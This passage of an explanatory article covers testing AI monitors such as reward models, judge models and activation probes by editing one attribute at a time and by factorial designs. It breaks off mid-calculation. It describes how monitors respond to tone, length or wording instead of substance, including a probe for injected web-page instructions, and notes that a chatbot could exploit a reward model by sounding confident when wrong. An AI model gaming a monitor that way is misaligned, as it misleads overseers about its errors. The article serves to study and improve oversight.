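# Testing what an AI monitor responds to by varying one attribute at a time

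## AI monitors and the test that varies one attribute

An AI monitor is a system that scores or flags the output or internal state of another AI system. Companies that build language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) use monitors to train those models and to catch false or harmful output before it reaches anyone. Many monitors return only a number or a one-word verdict, and even their builders may not know which features of an output affected the score. It can help to change one attribute of an output, such as its length or tone, and score both versions.

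Monitors differ in their inputs and outputs. A reward model takes in a prompt and a response, and *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes its output as a real number for the quality of the response. Developers train reward models on preferences between responses, then use the numbers to train other models. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a reward model scored answers to the question "What is the capital of Italy?" It gave "Rome" the highest score and "It is Rome" a lower one, and it lowered the score when the answer continued to "Rome, GA", a city in the US state of Georgia.

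A judge model is an ordinary language model instructed to grade, compare or flag outputs. It reads an output and a written criterion, then returns a verdict. For example, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) instructs the judge to return the letter H if at least one factual claim in a response conflicts with reliable information, and N if none does. A claim that is merely hard to verify does not count as a conflict.

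A classifier also takes in text, but it has learned its task from labelled examples and returns a label. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) surveys methods for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. It lists LettuceDetect, a model trained to mark the hallucinated parts of an answer.

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes in a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to each word, so it does not need the text. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) returns a harm score at every word or part of a word while the model is still writing. Researchers first used probes to learn what information a model's internal states hold. Probes later became safety monitors, partly because they take little compute to run, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For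 Gemini* (2026).

### What a good score on a test set leaves open

Consider a monitor that is meant to flag factual errors. It takes in a question and an answer and returns a number between 0 and 1, where higher means that an error is more likely. Its builders have a test set of correct and incorrect answers with labels, and they want to know how well the monitor separates the two groups. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a random bad case scores above a random good one, with ties counting half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

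AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a random bad case and S⁻ that of a random good one. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two correct ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer comes out on top in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC measures only how well a monitor ranks cases, but an alarm also needs a threshold. Gao tested a probe that monitored an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) for signs that it would obey instructions planted by an attacker. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold Gao set in advance to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

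The second gap, and the one that matters here, is that AUROC doesn't show which feature of an answer a monitor responds to. Suppose the error monitor has an AUROC of 0.90 on a test set for which people wrote most of the wrong answers in a confident tone, while the correct answers came from a more cautious source. Because tone correlates with the label in this set, a monitor could reach 0.90 either by checking facts or by only picking up words like "definitely". In the second case, tone would be a shortcut, or spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the data a system was built on but not in general.

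Answer length is one attribute a monitor may respond to. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested methods for predicting which answers were wrong when Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered questions from three datasets. Eigenscore, a method that measures how consistent the model's internal states are across repeated answers, reached a mean AUROC of 0.747, compared with 0.721 for the average length of those answers. Eigenscore also had a correlation of 0.83 with length, so much of its signal may have come from length. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark of AI answers about chest X-rays, length alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.782. Length is useful for predicting errors in such data, but a monitor that relies on it will flag long correct answers and miss short wrong ones, a pattern that can't be seen from its AUROC.

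A probe with an even higher score can have the same problem. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained a probe to recognise web pages on which an attacker had placed a banner with malicious instructions. It separated these from clean pages with an AUROC of 0.998. The researchers then replaced the instructions with gibberish that had the same number of characters, position, font and colour. They could not show that the probe scored the malicious banners higher than the gibberish ones, because the confidence interval for that comparison included 0.5. With only 20 pairs the interval was wide, so the probe may respond partly to content, but the AUROC of 0.998 is not evidence that it does.

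### One answer, two versions, two scores

Sorting existing answers by tone and comparing their average scores would not show whether a reward model responds to tone. Reber and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which the negative responses also have more typos. The averages for negative and positive responses will differ even if the reward model ignores tone and only penalises typos.

The alternative is to make the comparison yourself. Take one answer, edit it so that only the tone changes, and run the monitor on both. Here are invented scores for the error monitor, with a third version added for comparison:

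| Version | Answer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. | 0.20 |
| Confident | The Berlin Wall definitely fell in 1989. | 0.55 |
| Wrong | The Berlin Wall fell in 1987. | 0.24 |

The first two rows are a counterfactual pair, two versions of one output that are meant to differ only in the attribute under test, which here is tone. Both state the same fact, so a monitor of factual errors should give them the same score. This monitor's score changes by 0.35 between them, but by only 0.04 when the date is wrong. The third row, with the wrong date, is needed because a monitor that doesn't respond to tone might not respond to anything else either. For this reason, *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a toolkit for testing judge models, includes edits that should flip the verdict as well as edits that should not, such as a paraphrase or a change of layout.

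A difference within one pair may be due to chance, so researchers make many pairs and average the differences. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, ran a test very close to the running example. They started from sentences such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438" and either inserted a word like "probably" or changed the number. Then they fed the sentences to Llama 3.1 8B and computed several hallucination scores from its internal states, including the hidden score, which measures how spread out the states are. When questions on multiplication, history and counting were pooled, the hidden score detected hedged sentences with an AUROC of 0.69 and sentences with the largest numerical errors with an AUROC of only 0.57. The result for errors was low partly because normal scores differ between subjects. On multiplication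 alone, the AUROC was 0.92 for errors and 0.99 for hedges. Hedges were also easier to detect than errors in history and counting.

Judge models have shown the same sensitivity. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases of certainty or doubt to answers that people had already marked as correct or incorrect, leaving the content unchanged. A judge built on Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers when they had no such phrase, but only 47.8% when they included a phrase of doubt. On the incorrect answers, phrases of doubt raised the judge's accuracy from 46.8% to 87.2%, so a test using only hedged errors would have made it look excellent. With the larger 70B version, acceptance of correct answers fell only slightly, from 94.8% to 91.8%, and human judges based their decisions on correctness.

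AI judges may not always penalize hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts hedging phrases in VLFeedback, a dataset of response pairs about images that GPT-4V had rated. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. This is a correlation in existing data, so it has the weakness that Reber and colleagues describe: the hedged responses may have been better in other ways. The effect of tone also depends on the judge's instructions. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), more assertive wording in one of two candidate answers shifted the probability of the judge's verdict by at most 0.02 under one judging prompt and by 0.08 to 0.14 under another. The size and even the direction of the effect of tone therefore need to be measured for each monitor.

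The test can also vary attributes other than style. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and Wang (2025) deleted the question, kept the worked solution, and found that the reward models' scores hardly changed. Developers train such models to rank solutions partly by correctness, which seems to depend on the question.

### Where the bad outputs come from

The wrong date in the table is a synthetic failure, meaning that someone deliberately wrote or edited an output to contain a given fault. An elicited failure is one that the model produced itself, under a prompt or training meant to bring it out. A natural failure is one that the model produced in ordinary use or training, without anyone asking for it. Belikova and Rykov sort hallucination benchmarks in nearly the same way, but call the middle group "semi-natural". Among their examples, FAVA-Bench is synthetic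 because it consists of text with factual errors inserted. PsiloQA is semi-natural and contains the answers that models made up when they weren't given the passage they needed. RAGTruth is natural and contains outputs that models produced in the intended task and annotators later checked.

One reason to test a monitor on something other than natural failures, even when the aim is to catch them, is that some are rare. Factual errors on hard questions are common enough, but agents seldom carry out an attacker's instructions. Gao decided beforehand that the test needed at least 40 cases in which an agent did so, but got only 38, even with a benchmark full of planted attacks and ten attempts per case.

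Labeling responses by hand also takes a lot of work, whereas whoever inserts a synthetic error already knows where it is. For *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) collected 5,620 responses from five open models and had two raters score them. The raters' first agreement on tone was 0.498, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they had to reread the definitions and score tone again. The researchers later checked 468 replies and relabeled 247 of them, mostly requests for clarification that the raters had counted as wrong answers.

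The last reason makes the paired test possible. Natural failures differ from good outputs in many ways at once. A wrong answer may be longer, on a harder subject and in a different tone, and collecting more such data doesn't guarantee that these differences will occur separately. An experimenter who writes the inputs can vary them one at a time. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people read AI explanations, assigned a hedged, neutral or confident tone at random, whether or not the explanation contained an error. Belikova and Rykov accept that synthetic data allows this kind of control, but they warn that it may carry traces of how it was made and that performance on it may not transfer to natural failures.

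### Three claims that one result may not support

Suppose the average difference over several hundred pairs is still 0.35. What has the experimenter learned about the monitor? *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a useful vocabulary, which it takes from the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell. It concerns trials with human participants, but the distinctions carry over. (Their scheme has a further part, on whether the statistics are sound.)

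The paired test is strongest on internal validity, which means that the difference between the test inputs caused the difference in score. The question and the monitor stay the same, so if the scores differ by more than the monitor's own random variation, the edit caused the difference. Jeffries (2026) reports an unusually clear case in *Who Verifies the Tools?*. He showed judge models a false answer, for example that an archive holds exactly 20 documents from 1920, along with the search result it was based on. One version of the result began "Found 20 document(s)", and the other included the fact that these were the first 20 of 4,772. For three types of omission, the judges accepted the false answer 90 times out of 90 with the first kind of wording and 0 times out of 90 with the second.

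A test has construct validity if the attribute it names is the one the experimenter varied. Adding "definitely" makes a sentence more confident, but it also makes the sentence longer and introduces a particular word. If the experimenter tries "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989, and there is no doubt about it" and the score stays at 0.20, then the monitor responds to a word, and the claim that it reacts to confident tone is false, even though the edit caused every difference in the original test. Jeffries's experiment has a milder version of this problem. Some of his fuller search results also told the reader how to treat the missing documents, so the flips show the effect of the whole text, not of disclosure alone.

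External validity means that the result also holds for natural failures. Jeffries checked this separately by giving judges the false answers that agents had actually written after reading the incomplete results. The judges accepted 92% to 95% of these answers for the same three types of omission. He does not attribute these rates to the wording, because agents that see different search results write different answers.

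The answers that Sadi and colleagues collected are less favourable to the error monitor. Nobody wrote the errors by hand, although the researchers had removed a key detail from half of the questions. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used assertive words such as "definitely", while 73.2% were plain statements or mildly qualified, and the rest were hedged. Even a large effect of "definitely" in the test would therefore apply to only about one wrong answer in fifty. Of the hedged answers, 64.0% were wrong, compared with 40.2% of the unhedged ones, and ranking answers by how hedged they were predicted error with an AUROC of 0.56. A monitor that relied on confidence alone, treating more confident answers as more likely to be wrong, would reverse that ranking. Its AUROC would be 0.44, slightly worse than guessing and far below the original 0.90.

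## Choosing the attribute and the effect to measure

Comparing the average scores of existing outputs with and without an attribute is quick, but it misleads if the attribute tends to come with something else, such as typos. If W is 1 for outputs with the attribute and 0 for the others, and R is the monitor's score, this naive comparison is

naive difference = (mean of R where W = 1) − (mean of R where W = 0).

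Suppose a reward model gives 5 points to answers without typos and 4 to answers with typos, whether or not they hedge. In the dataset, 80% of the hedged answers have typos, compared with 20% of the unhedged ones, perhaps because the hedged answers come from a forum where people type in a hurry.

| Answers | With typos (4 points) | Without typos (5 points) | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedged | 80% | 20% | 4.2 |
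| Unhedged | 20% | 80% | 4.8 |

The naive difference is −0.6, so hedging seems to lower the score by more than half a point. Collecting more answers of the same kind would only make this wrong estimate more precise. Comparing hedged with unhedged answers separately among those with typos and those without would give the correct result of zero, but only someone who already suspected typos would do this. Real answers also differ in features that nobody has listed.

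Reber and colleagues showed the problem on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The length of a review should have almost no effect on its score. They drew samples of about 9,000 reviews, in which the share of positive reviews that were long rose from half to all. The naive difference in score between long and short reviews grew from sample to sample, although the classifier stayed the same. On real reward models, the naive difference was much larger than their causal estimate (which comes from rewriting each response twice) for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller for sentiment. One of these models was designed to be less biased towards length, and the causal estimate suggests that it improved less than the naive comparison implies.

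### The effect on which answers?

The quantity to estimate instead is the difference in score within a counterfactual pair. For a prompt X, let Y(1) be the version with the attribute and Y(0) the version without it. Only one of the two is in the dataset, so the experimenter has to write the other. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean difference in score over all outputs:

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))],

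where E stands for the average. The same difference can also be averaged over only the outputs that have the attribute, which gives the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), or over only those that lack it, which gives the effect on the untreated (ATU):

ATT = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 1]

ATU = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 0].

If a share p of the outputs has the attribute, then ATE = p × ATT + (1 − p) × ATU.

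Reber and colleagues warn that there is no reason to expect the ATT, ATU and ATE to agree. In an invented example, a reward model deducts 2 points for hedging in a short factual answer but only 0.5 in a long explanation. Long explanations make up 90% of a chatbot's hedged answers and 20% of its unhedged ones. The ATT is then 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.65, and the ATU is 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.70. If the chatbot hedges a quarter of its answers, the ATE is −1.44.

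A developer who worries that training on this reward model will remove the chatbot's existing hedges needs the ATT, which shows that removing them raises the score by 0.65 points on average. A developer who wants the chatbot to hedge more needs the ATU, which measures how much the reward model would penalize the added hedges. The ATE compares hedging every answer with hedging none. It is a reasonable choice for comparing two monitors on the same outputs, but it changes with the mix of outputs even if the monitor stays the same.

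The choice determines whether the edits remove the attribute or add it. For hedging, estimating the ATT means removing hedges from hedged answers, while estimating the ATU means adding hedges to plain answers. The Berlin Wall pair, which adds "definitely" to a plain sentence, belongs to an ATU test. Its result of 0.35 does not measure the effect for answers that were assertive before any editing, which may be on other subjects and may already contain several such words.

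### Attributes that cannot change alone

All three formulas assume that a version exists which differs only in the attribute. This is nearly true for typos but often isn't for helpfulness, because an answer usually becomes more helpful by gaining information, which usually makes it longer. An editor who has to keep both the content and the length may be able to change little except the order and clarity of the sentences, which is a narrower attribute than most people mean by "helpful".

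The instruction to the editor (often a language model) partly defines the attribute. Reber and colleagues compare "Rewrite this response to be more helpful" with a longer instruction that also asks for additional relevant information or clarification. The two instructions will produce different rewrites, so each measures the effect of a different attribute. In practice, an experimenter writes an instruction, reads the resulting rewrites and adjusts the instruction.

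Some texts can't naturally have the attribute. When Reber and colleagues had a model change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, the result was a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". So they used only datasets in which the attribute made sense throughout. Intent to deceive is even harder to vary because it is not a property of the text, so no edit can insert it.

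Epidemiologists have argued about this problem for years. Miguel Hernán, whom Reber and colleagues cite, argues that we can't clearly answer whether drinking fresh water kills until we specify how much water and from which source. He and Sarah Taubman applied the same argument to obesity. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* summarises their reasoning that exercise and liposuction can bring a person to the same weight but may affect mortality differently, so "the effect of obesity" is too vague unless the researcher names the intervention.

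That article objects that epidemiologists would then have to stop treating obesity or high cholesterol as causes and could study only interventions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl makes a different objection in a post on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2015). He argues that practical interventions tend to have side effects, and researchers have to account for these when estimating an effect, but the effect itself doesn't depend on the side effects. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* concedes that body mass index is only a coarse proxy for obesity, which would take many factors to describe fully.

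Pearl's view fits attributes such as typos or hedging. If an editor adds a hedge and also tidies the grammar, the tidying is a side effect to remove, and it still makes sense to ask about the effect of hedging. Pearl's view is harder to apply to helpfulness. If an edit makes a response more helpful by adding information, people can disagree about whether that information is a side effect or part of helpfulness. For helpfulness, it is safer to follow Hernán and report the effect of a particular instruction, or to split the attribute into factors that an editor can change separately.

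### Names on job applications

Social scientists faced the same difficulty when they tested employers for racial discrimination. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They usually sent each employer a stronger pair and a weaker pair. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively African American name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with African American names.

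Because the names were assigned at random, they must have caused the gap. Whether race caused it is less certain, and Bertrand and Mullainathan list assigning names rather than race among the study's weaknesses. An employer who reads "Latoya" may also infer that the applicant comes from a poor family. To check this, the researchers looked up how many mothers of children with each name had finished high school. If employers cared about class, names from more educated families should have received more callbacks within each race and sex. The correlation was negative in all four groups but never statistically significant, and each name had appeared on only about 70 to 200 résumés. A better address also didn't help applicants with African American names more than it helped the others.

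Birth records show which families use a name, but an employer acts on what the name brings to mind. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 people which race they associated with a series of names. Respondents identified Black names as Black 91.8% of the time when the names were most typical of less educated mothers, but 59.5% of the time when they were most typical of highly educated mothers. In New York birth records, about 92% of children named DaQuan have Black mothers, as do about 92% of those named Jabari, but 12.8% of the DaQuans' mothers had been to college, compared with 56.8% of the Jabaris' mothers. A researcher who picks names that clearly signal race will therefore tend to pick names from less educated families. Gaddis recommends testing, before the experiment, how people perceive the names, which fewer than one in five earlier studies had done.

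Gaddis measured only perceived race. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) also measured perceived class, in five surveys with 11,530 respondents. On average, people assumed that someone with a Black name had less education, a lower income and a lower social class than someone with a white name. The difference in perceived class persisted when both were stated to have the same high school or state university degree, and a much smaller difference remained when both were stated to have graduated from an Ivy League university. This weakens the earlier reassurance from mothers' education, but it doesn't show that class explains the gap in callbacks, because the surveys prompted people to think about class and employers reading résumés aren't prompted to do so.

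Whether the class signal is a flaw depends on the question. As Crabtree and colleagues point out, assumptions about class may be part of how racial discrimination works, and a design that removes them would then remove part of the effect. Researchers who want the combined effect can leave the signal in. Those who want to separate the two can use names that suggest the same class, or vary race and class independently. In either case, they should test the names first and state which effect they are measuring. The same choice comes up with hedging. If a judge model gives "I think the wall fell in 1989" a lower score because it treats "I think" as a sign that the writer doesn't know, that inference is part of the total effect of hedging. A developer should include it when measuring whether hedged answers lose points, but exclude it when measuring whether the judge penalizes cautious style itself.

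### Facts that the text does not mention

An edit that changes only one attribute in a text can still change what a reader believes about other things. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) call two versions of a text information equivalent if they leave the reader with the same beliefs about background facts, meaning those that the attribute under study shouldn't affect. If Z is the version a person reads and B is that person's beliefs about the background, the condition is B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every person.

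They tested the condition on 3,080 Americans, who read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. The text described the country as either a democracy or not a democracy, and respondents said whether they would support using force against it. To find out what else the label conveyed, the researchers also asked ten placebo questions about background facts on which the two groups should have agreed, including the country's region, wealth, religion, oil reserves and trade with the United States. In the basic version, the groups differed on all ten. People who read "democracy" were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly white and Christian country allied with the United States, so any difference in support for war could have come from those beliefs.

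The researchers compared three remedies. Telling respondents to think of the situation in general terms had little effect. Adding details on military strength, trade and alliances reduced the differences on those facts and closely related ones, but left large differences on region, religion and oil. The most effective remedy was a story that made the form of government a matter of luck. In the story, an officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy, who either survived and the democracy continued, or died and the army took over.

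The last two remedies have drawbacks. Each added detail narrows the range of plausible scenarios, and a badly chosen one can make the problem worse. If the text places the country in the Middle East, for instance, readers will infer even more about its likely religion from the word "democracy". With the assassination story, the measured effect applies only to fragile democracies, and readers may feel sympathy for a president who survives. The label "democracy" still reduced support for war in all three designs, and by slightly more in the assassination version, so the main conclusion held.

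An experimenter can run the same kind of placebo test on a judge model by asking it, after it has read the hedged or the plain version, how difficult the question was or how much the writer knows about the subject. The judge model's answers may not reflect what changed its score. A reward model that returns a single number can't answer such questions, so for that kind of monitor it is usually best to claim only the total effect of the edit.

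### What to write down first

Dafoe and colleagues begin their recommendations by telling researchers to state the quantity of interest and to consider which background features usually go with the attribute. For a monitor, this can take the form of a single sentence, written before anyone generates any text. It should specify the edit, what the edit must leave unchanged, what may change along with it, and the outputs to which it applies. For the error monitor, it might be:

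> The effect to measure is the average change in the monitor's score when an editor adds one phrase of doubt to an answer that has none. The editor takes the phrase from a fixed list, adds no more than four words, and leaves the facts, layout and typos as they are. The answers are the chatbot's responses to history questions in March.

This is an average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU), because the edit applies to answers without hedges. The four-word limit allows for a small change in length, and the mention of history questions makes clear that the result doesn't cover medical advice. A second editor can check the sentence by using it to edit a few answers. If the two editors make different kinds of changes, the attribute is still too vague.

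"More helpful" would probably fail that check. "Adds one correct and relevant fact, in no more than twenty words" is more likely to pass, but the experimenter should then report the result as the effect of adding a fact rather than of helpfulness.

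## Crossing several attributes in a factorial design

Real answers usually differ in several attributes at once, and the effect of one may depend on another. A reward model might deduct many points for a wrong date in a plain answer but only a few in a confident one. An experimenter who inserts errors only into plain answers would miss this. A full factorial design can reveal it because it includes every combination of the attributes' levels (the values each attribute takes in the experiment, such as short and long).

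The statistician Ronald Fisher developed factorial design for agricultural experiments at Rothamsted, a research station in England. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) argued that the answer to one question often depends on another that the experimenter has left out. He therefore rejected as "wholly mistaken" a common saying among people who ran field trials, that one should ask Nature only one question at a time.

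Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, imagined a dispute between two researchers studying a new crop. One compares fertilizers on a single variety, and the other compares varieties with a single fertilizer. After three years, the second researcher announces that a different variety is much better. The fertilizer results may be worthless because they apply to a variety that nobody will grow. But the first researcher can reply that the comparison of varieties used a fertilizer that nobody will recommend. Testing every variety with every fertilizer would have prevented the dispute.

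### Eight versions of each answer

Suppose an editor takes several hundred short, correct, plainly worded answers and writes eight versions of each, varying factual error (E), confident tone (T) and length (L). A reward model scores every version. The table below shows invented mean scores. A plus sign means the answer is wrong, confident or long. Each of the last two columns of signs is the product of the signs for the attributes it names.

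| Version | E | T | L | E×T | E×T×L | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short, correct, plain | − | − | − | + | − | 5.0 |
| Short, correct, confident | − | + | − | − | + | 5.4 |
| Short, wrong, plain | + | − | − | − | + | 3.0 |
| Short, wrong, confident | + | + | − | + | − | 4.4 |
| Long, correct, plain | − | − | + | + | + | 5.6 |
| Long, correct, confident | − | + | + | − | − | 6.0 |
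| Long, wrong, plain | + | − | + | − | − | 3.6 |
| Long, wrong, confident | + | + | + | + | + | 5.0 |

The main effect of an attribute is the mean of the four scores with a plus sign in its column, minus the mean of the four with a minus sign:

E = (3.0 + 4.4 + 3.6 + 5.0)/4 − (5.0 + 5.4 + 5.6 + 6.0)/4 = 4.0 − 5.5 = −1.5

T = (5.4 + 4.4 + 6.0 + 5.0)/4 − (5.0 + 3.0 + 5.6 + 3.6)/4 = 5.2 − 4.3 = +0.9

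L = (5.6 + 6.0 + 3.6 + 5.0)/4 − (5.0 + 5.4 + 3.0 + 4.4)/4 = 5.05 − 4.45 = +0.6

Two attributes interact if the effect of one depends on the level of the other, a definition that Bailey (2017), in *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments*, traces to Fisher's book *The Design of Experiments*. Here, a confident tone adds 0.4 points to a correct answer and 1.4 to a wrong one. Yates defines the interaction as half the difference between these two effects:

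E×T = (1.4 − 0.4)/2 = +0.5.

The plus and minus signs in the E×T column give the same result. All the other interactions are zero because length adds 0.6 regardless of the answer's tone or correctness.

A developer should worry about this interaction more than about the main effect of tone. An error lowers the score by 2.0 points in a plain answer but by only 1.0 in a confident one, so a chatbot trained on this reward model would gain the most from sounding confident when it is wrong.

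Changing one attribute at a time would miss this. The experimenter would start from the short, correct, plain answer, which scores 5.0, and find that an error changes the score by −2.0, a confident tone by +0.4 and extra length by +0.6. These add up to a predicted score of 5.0 − 2.0 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 4.0 for the answer with all three attributes, but its true score is 5.0. More data would not correct the prediction, because no answer in such a test is both wrong and confident.

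Varying one factor at a time can miss valuable interactions. *Do Interactions Matter?* (Box, 1989) describes an experiment at SKF, a maker of ball bearings, that crossed the heat treatment of the inner ring, the fit between the outer ring and the balls, and the design of the cage that holds the balls. The cage made little difference, but increasing the other two together made the bearings last five times as long. Companies had been making such bearings for decades, and Box thinks this interaction was probably discovered so late because most engineers had varied only one factor at a time.

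### How one score serves every comparison

Eight versions may seem more expensive than the four that a one-at-a-time test needs, but for the same total number of scores the factorial design gives more precise estimates of the main effects. Let σ² be the variance of a single score around the mean for its version, and N the total number of scores. In the factorial design, each main effect compares the mean of N/2 scores with the mean of the other N/2, so its variance is

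σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N.

Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, give the same formula for all main effects and interactions in a full factorial with two levels per attribute. A one-at-a-time test with four equal groups compares N/4 scores with N/4 others, which gives

σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4) = 8σ²/N.

Varying one attribute at a time, with four equal groups, takes twice as many scores as the factorial design to estimate each main effect with the same precision. Making the baseline group larger than the other three helps only slightly, because even the best split reduces the variance of each estimate from 8σ²/N to about 7.5σ²/N. With N = 800 scores and σ = 1, the standard error of a main effect is 0.07 in the factorial design and 0.10 in the test with four equal groups.

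The difference arises because every score in the factorial design contributes to every comparison. The score of a long, wrong, plain answer counts among the wrong answers in estimating E, among the plain ones in estimating T and among the long ones in estimating L. In the one-at-a-time test, the scores of the confident answers don't contribute to the estimate of L. Two experiments at Rothamsted show the same contrast. On the Broadbalk wheat field, the estimated effect of a mineral salt mostly depended on the difference between two plots. The Hoosfield barley experiment of 1852 combined the treatments, so almost the whole field contributed to the comparison between potash and no potash.

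A factorial design also provides what Walker (1938), in *Factorial Designs in Agricultural Experiments*, calls a "wider inductive basis". If a confident tone raises the scores of both short and long answers, whether correct or wrong, the experimenter has better grounds to expect the same effect elsewhere than after any number of tests on short, correct answers alone.

If tone interacts with correctness, the experimenter will want to know how tone affects the scores of wrong answers alone. This estimate compares N/4 scores with N/4 others and has a variance of 8σ²/N, the same as in the one-at-a-time test. The factorial design does worse only if all three attributes interact. The effect of tone then has to be estimated separately for each combination of the other two attributes, such as long wrong answers, and each estimate has a variance of 16σ²/N.

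These formulas assume that the scores are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but eight versions of one answer will have correlated scores because they share a subject and much of their wording. Each set of eight is like a block in an agricultural experiment, a piece of land on which every treatment appears, so that differences in fertility between blocks cancel out. An experimenter can therefore calculate the effects within each set, then estimate the standard error from their spread across the original answers.

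Scoring the same text again doesn't count as a new observation. Bailey raises the same problem with an experiment on paper helicopters, in which the two flight times for most designs were surprisingly close. She asks whether the students made two helicopters of each design or flew one helicopter twice, which would be pseudo-replication. Most reward models return the same number every time for the same text, so scoring one answer ten times still gives only one observation. Replication requires new answers and several wordings of each version.

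### Averages that hide opposite effects

An attribute with a main effect near zero can still matter, because its effects at different levels of another attribute can cancel out. The lecture notes *Factorial designs at two levels* analyse a chemical experiment that crossed temperature, concentration and choice of two catalysts. Switching catalysts changed the yield by only 1.5 units on average, which was not statistically significant. But the second catalyst raised the yield by 11.5 units at the higher temperature and reduced it by 8.5 at the lower one.

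A judge model could behave in the same way if it rewarded hedging in medical answers and penalized it in arithmetic. Bailey quotes the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who called testing main effects in the presence of an interaction "an exercise in fatuity" unless the researcher has some additional input. In the reward model example, the main effect of tone is less misleading because confidence raises the score of both correct and wrong answers. But the main effect of 0.9 is an average that matches neither group in the table. The separate effects, 0.4 for correct answers and 1.4 for wrong ones, are the figures to report.

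The coefficients in a published regression also depend on how the researchers coded the levels. *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* (Rocke, 2026) analyses the same chemical data with the low level coded as 0 and the high level as 1. The coefficient for temperature is then 12, although the main effect is 23. Both are correct, because 12 is the effect of temperature when the other two factors are at their low levels, and 23 is the average over all their levels. For the reward model, 0/1 coding gives −2.0 for an error and +1.0 for its interaction with tone, while coding the levels as −1 and +1 gives −0.75 and +0.25, half of the effects calculated above. Someone who compares interactions from different papers without checking the coding could therefore be wrong by a factor of four.

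Detecting an interaction also takes more data than its formula suggests. In Yates's convention, an interaction has the same variance as a main effect, but it is only half the difference people usually care about. The full difference between 1.4 and 0.4 has variance 16σ²/N, so detecting it takes four times as many scores as detecting a main effect of the same size. In Yates's own data on peas, nitrogen raised the total yield of six plots by 47.8 pounds without potash and by 19.6 pounds with it. If that difference was real, an experimenter who tested nitrogen only on plots with potash would have wrongly dismissed its benefit as trivial. But the interaction was not statistically significant, and Yates recommended using the average effect until other experiments showed a consistent pattern.

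Whether two attributes interact can also depend on the scale. Yates stresses that the statistician provisionally imposes the assumption that effects add up, and that it isn't implicit in the data. Suppose the developer uses the reward model to flag every answer that scores below 4.5. It flags three of the four wrong answers and misses the long confident one, which scores 5.0. Length and errors don't interact in the scores, but they do in the flags, because some wrong answers go unflagged when they are long, while length makes no difference to whether correct answers are flagged. It is best to choose the scale on which people will use the monitor, or to report both.

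A test with two levels of an attribute also cannot show whether its effect is curved. In an oats trial with four levels of nitrogen, Yates found that a straight line accounted for about 98% of the variation due to nitrogen, so two levels would have been enough to describe it. The effect of length may not follow a straight line. If a reward model scores answers of 150 words higher than answers of 50 or 400, a test with only 50 and 400 words could find no effect of length. Adding a third level of length to the example would increase the number of versions from eight to twelve.

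### Running only some of the combinations

The number of versions doubles with each new attribute, from 8 for three attributes to 32 for five and 256 for eight. A fractional factorial design uses only some of these versions, but this makes some effects impossible to tell apart.

Take the four versions in the table that have a plus sign in the E×T×L column. They are the answers with only an error (3.0), only a confident tone (5.4), only extra length (5.6) and all three (5.0). The main effect of length now comes out as

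L = (5.6 + 5.0)/2 − (3.0 + 5.4)/2 = 5.3 − 4.2 = 1.1,

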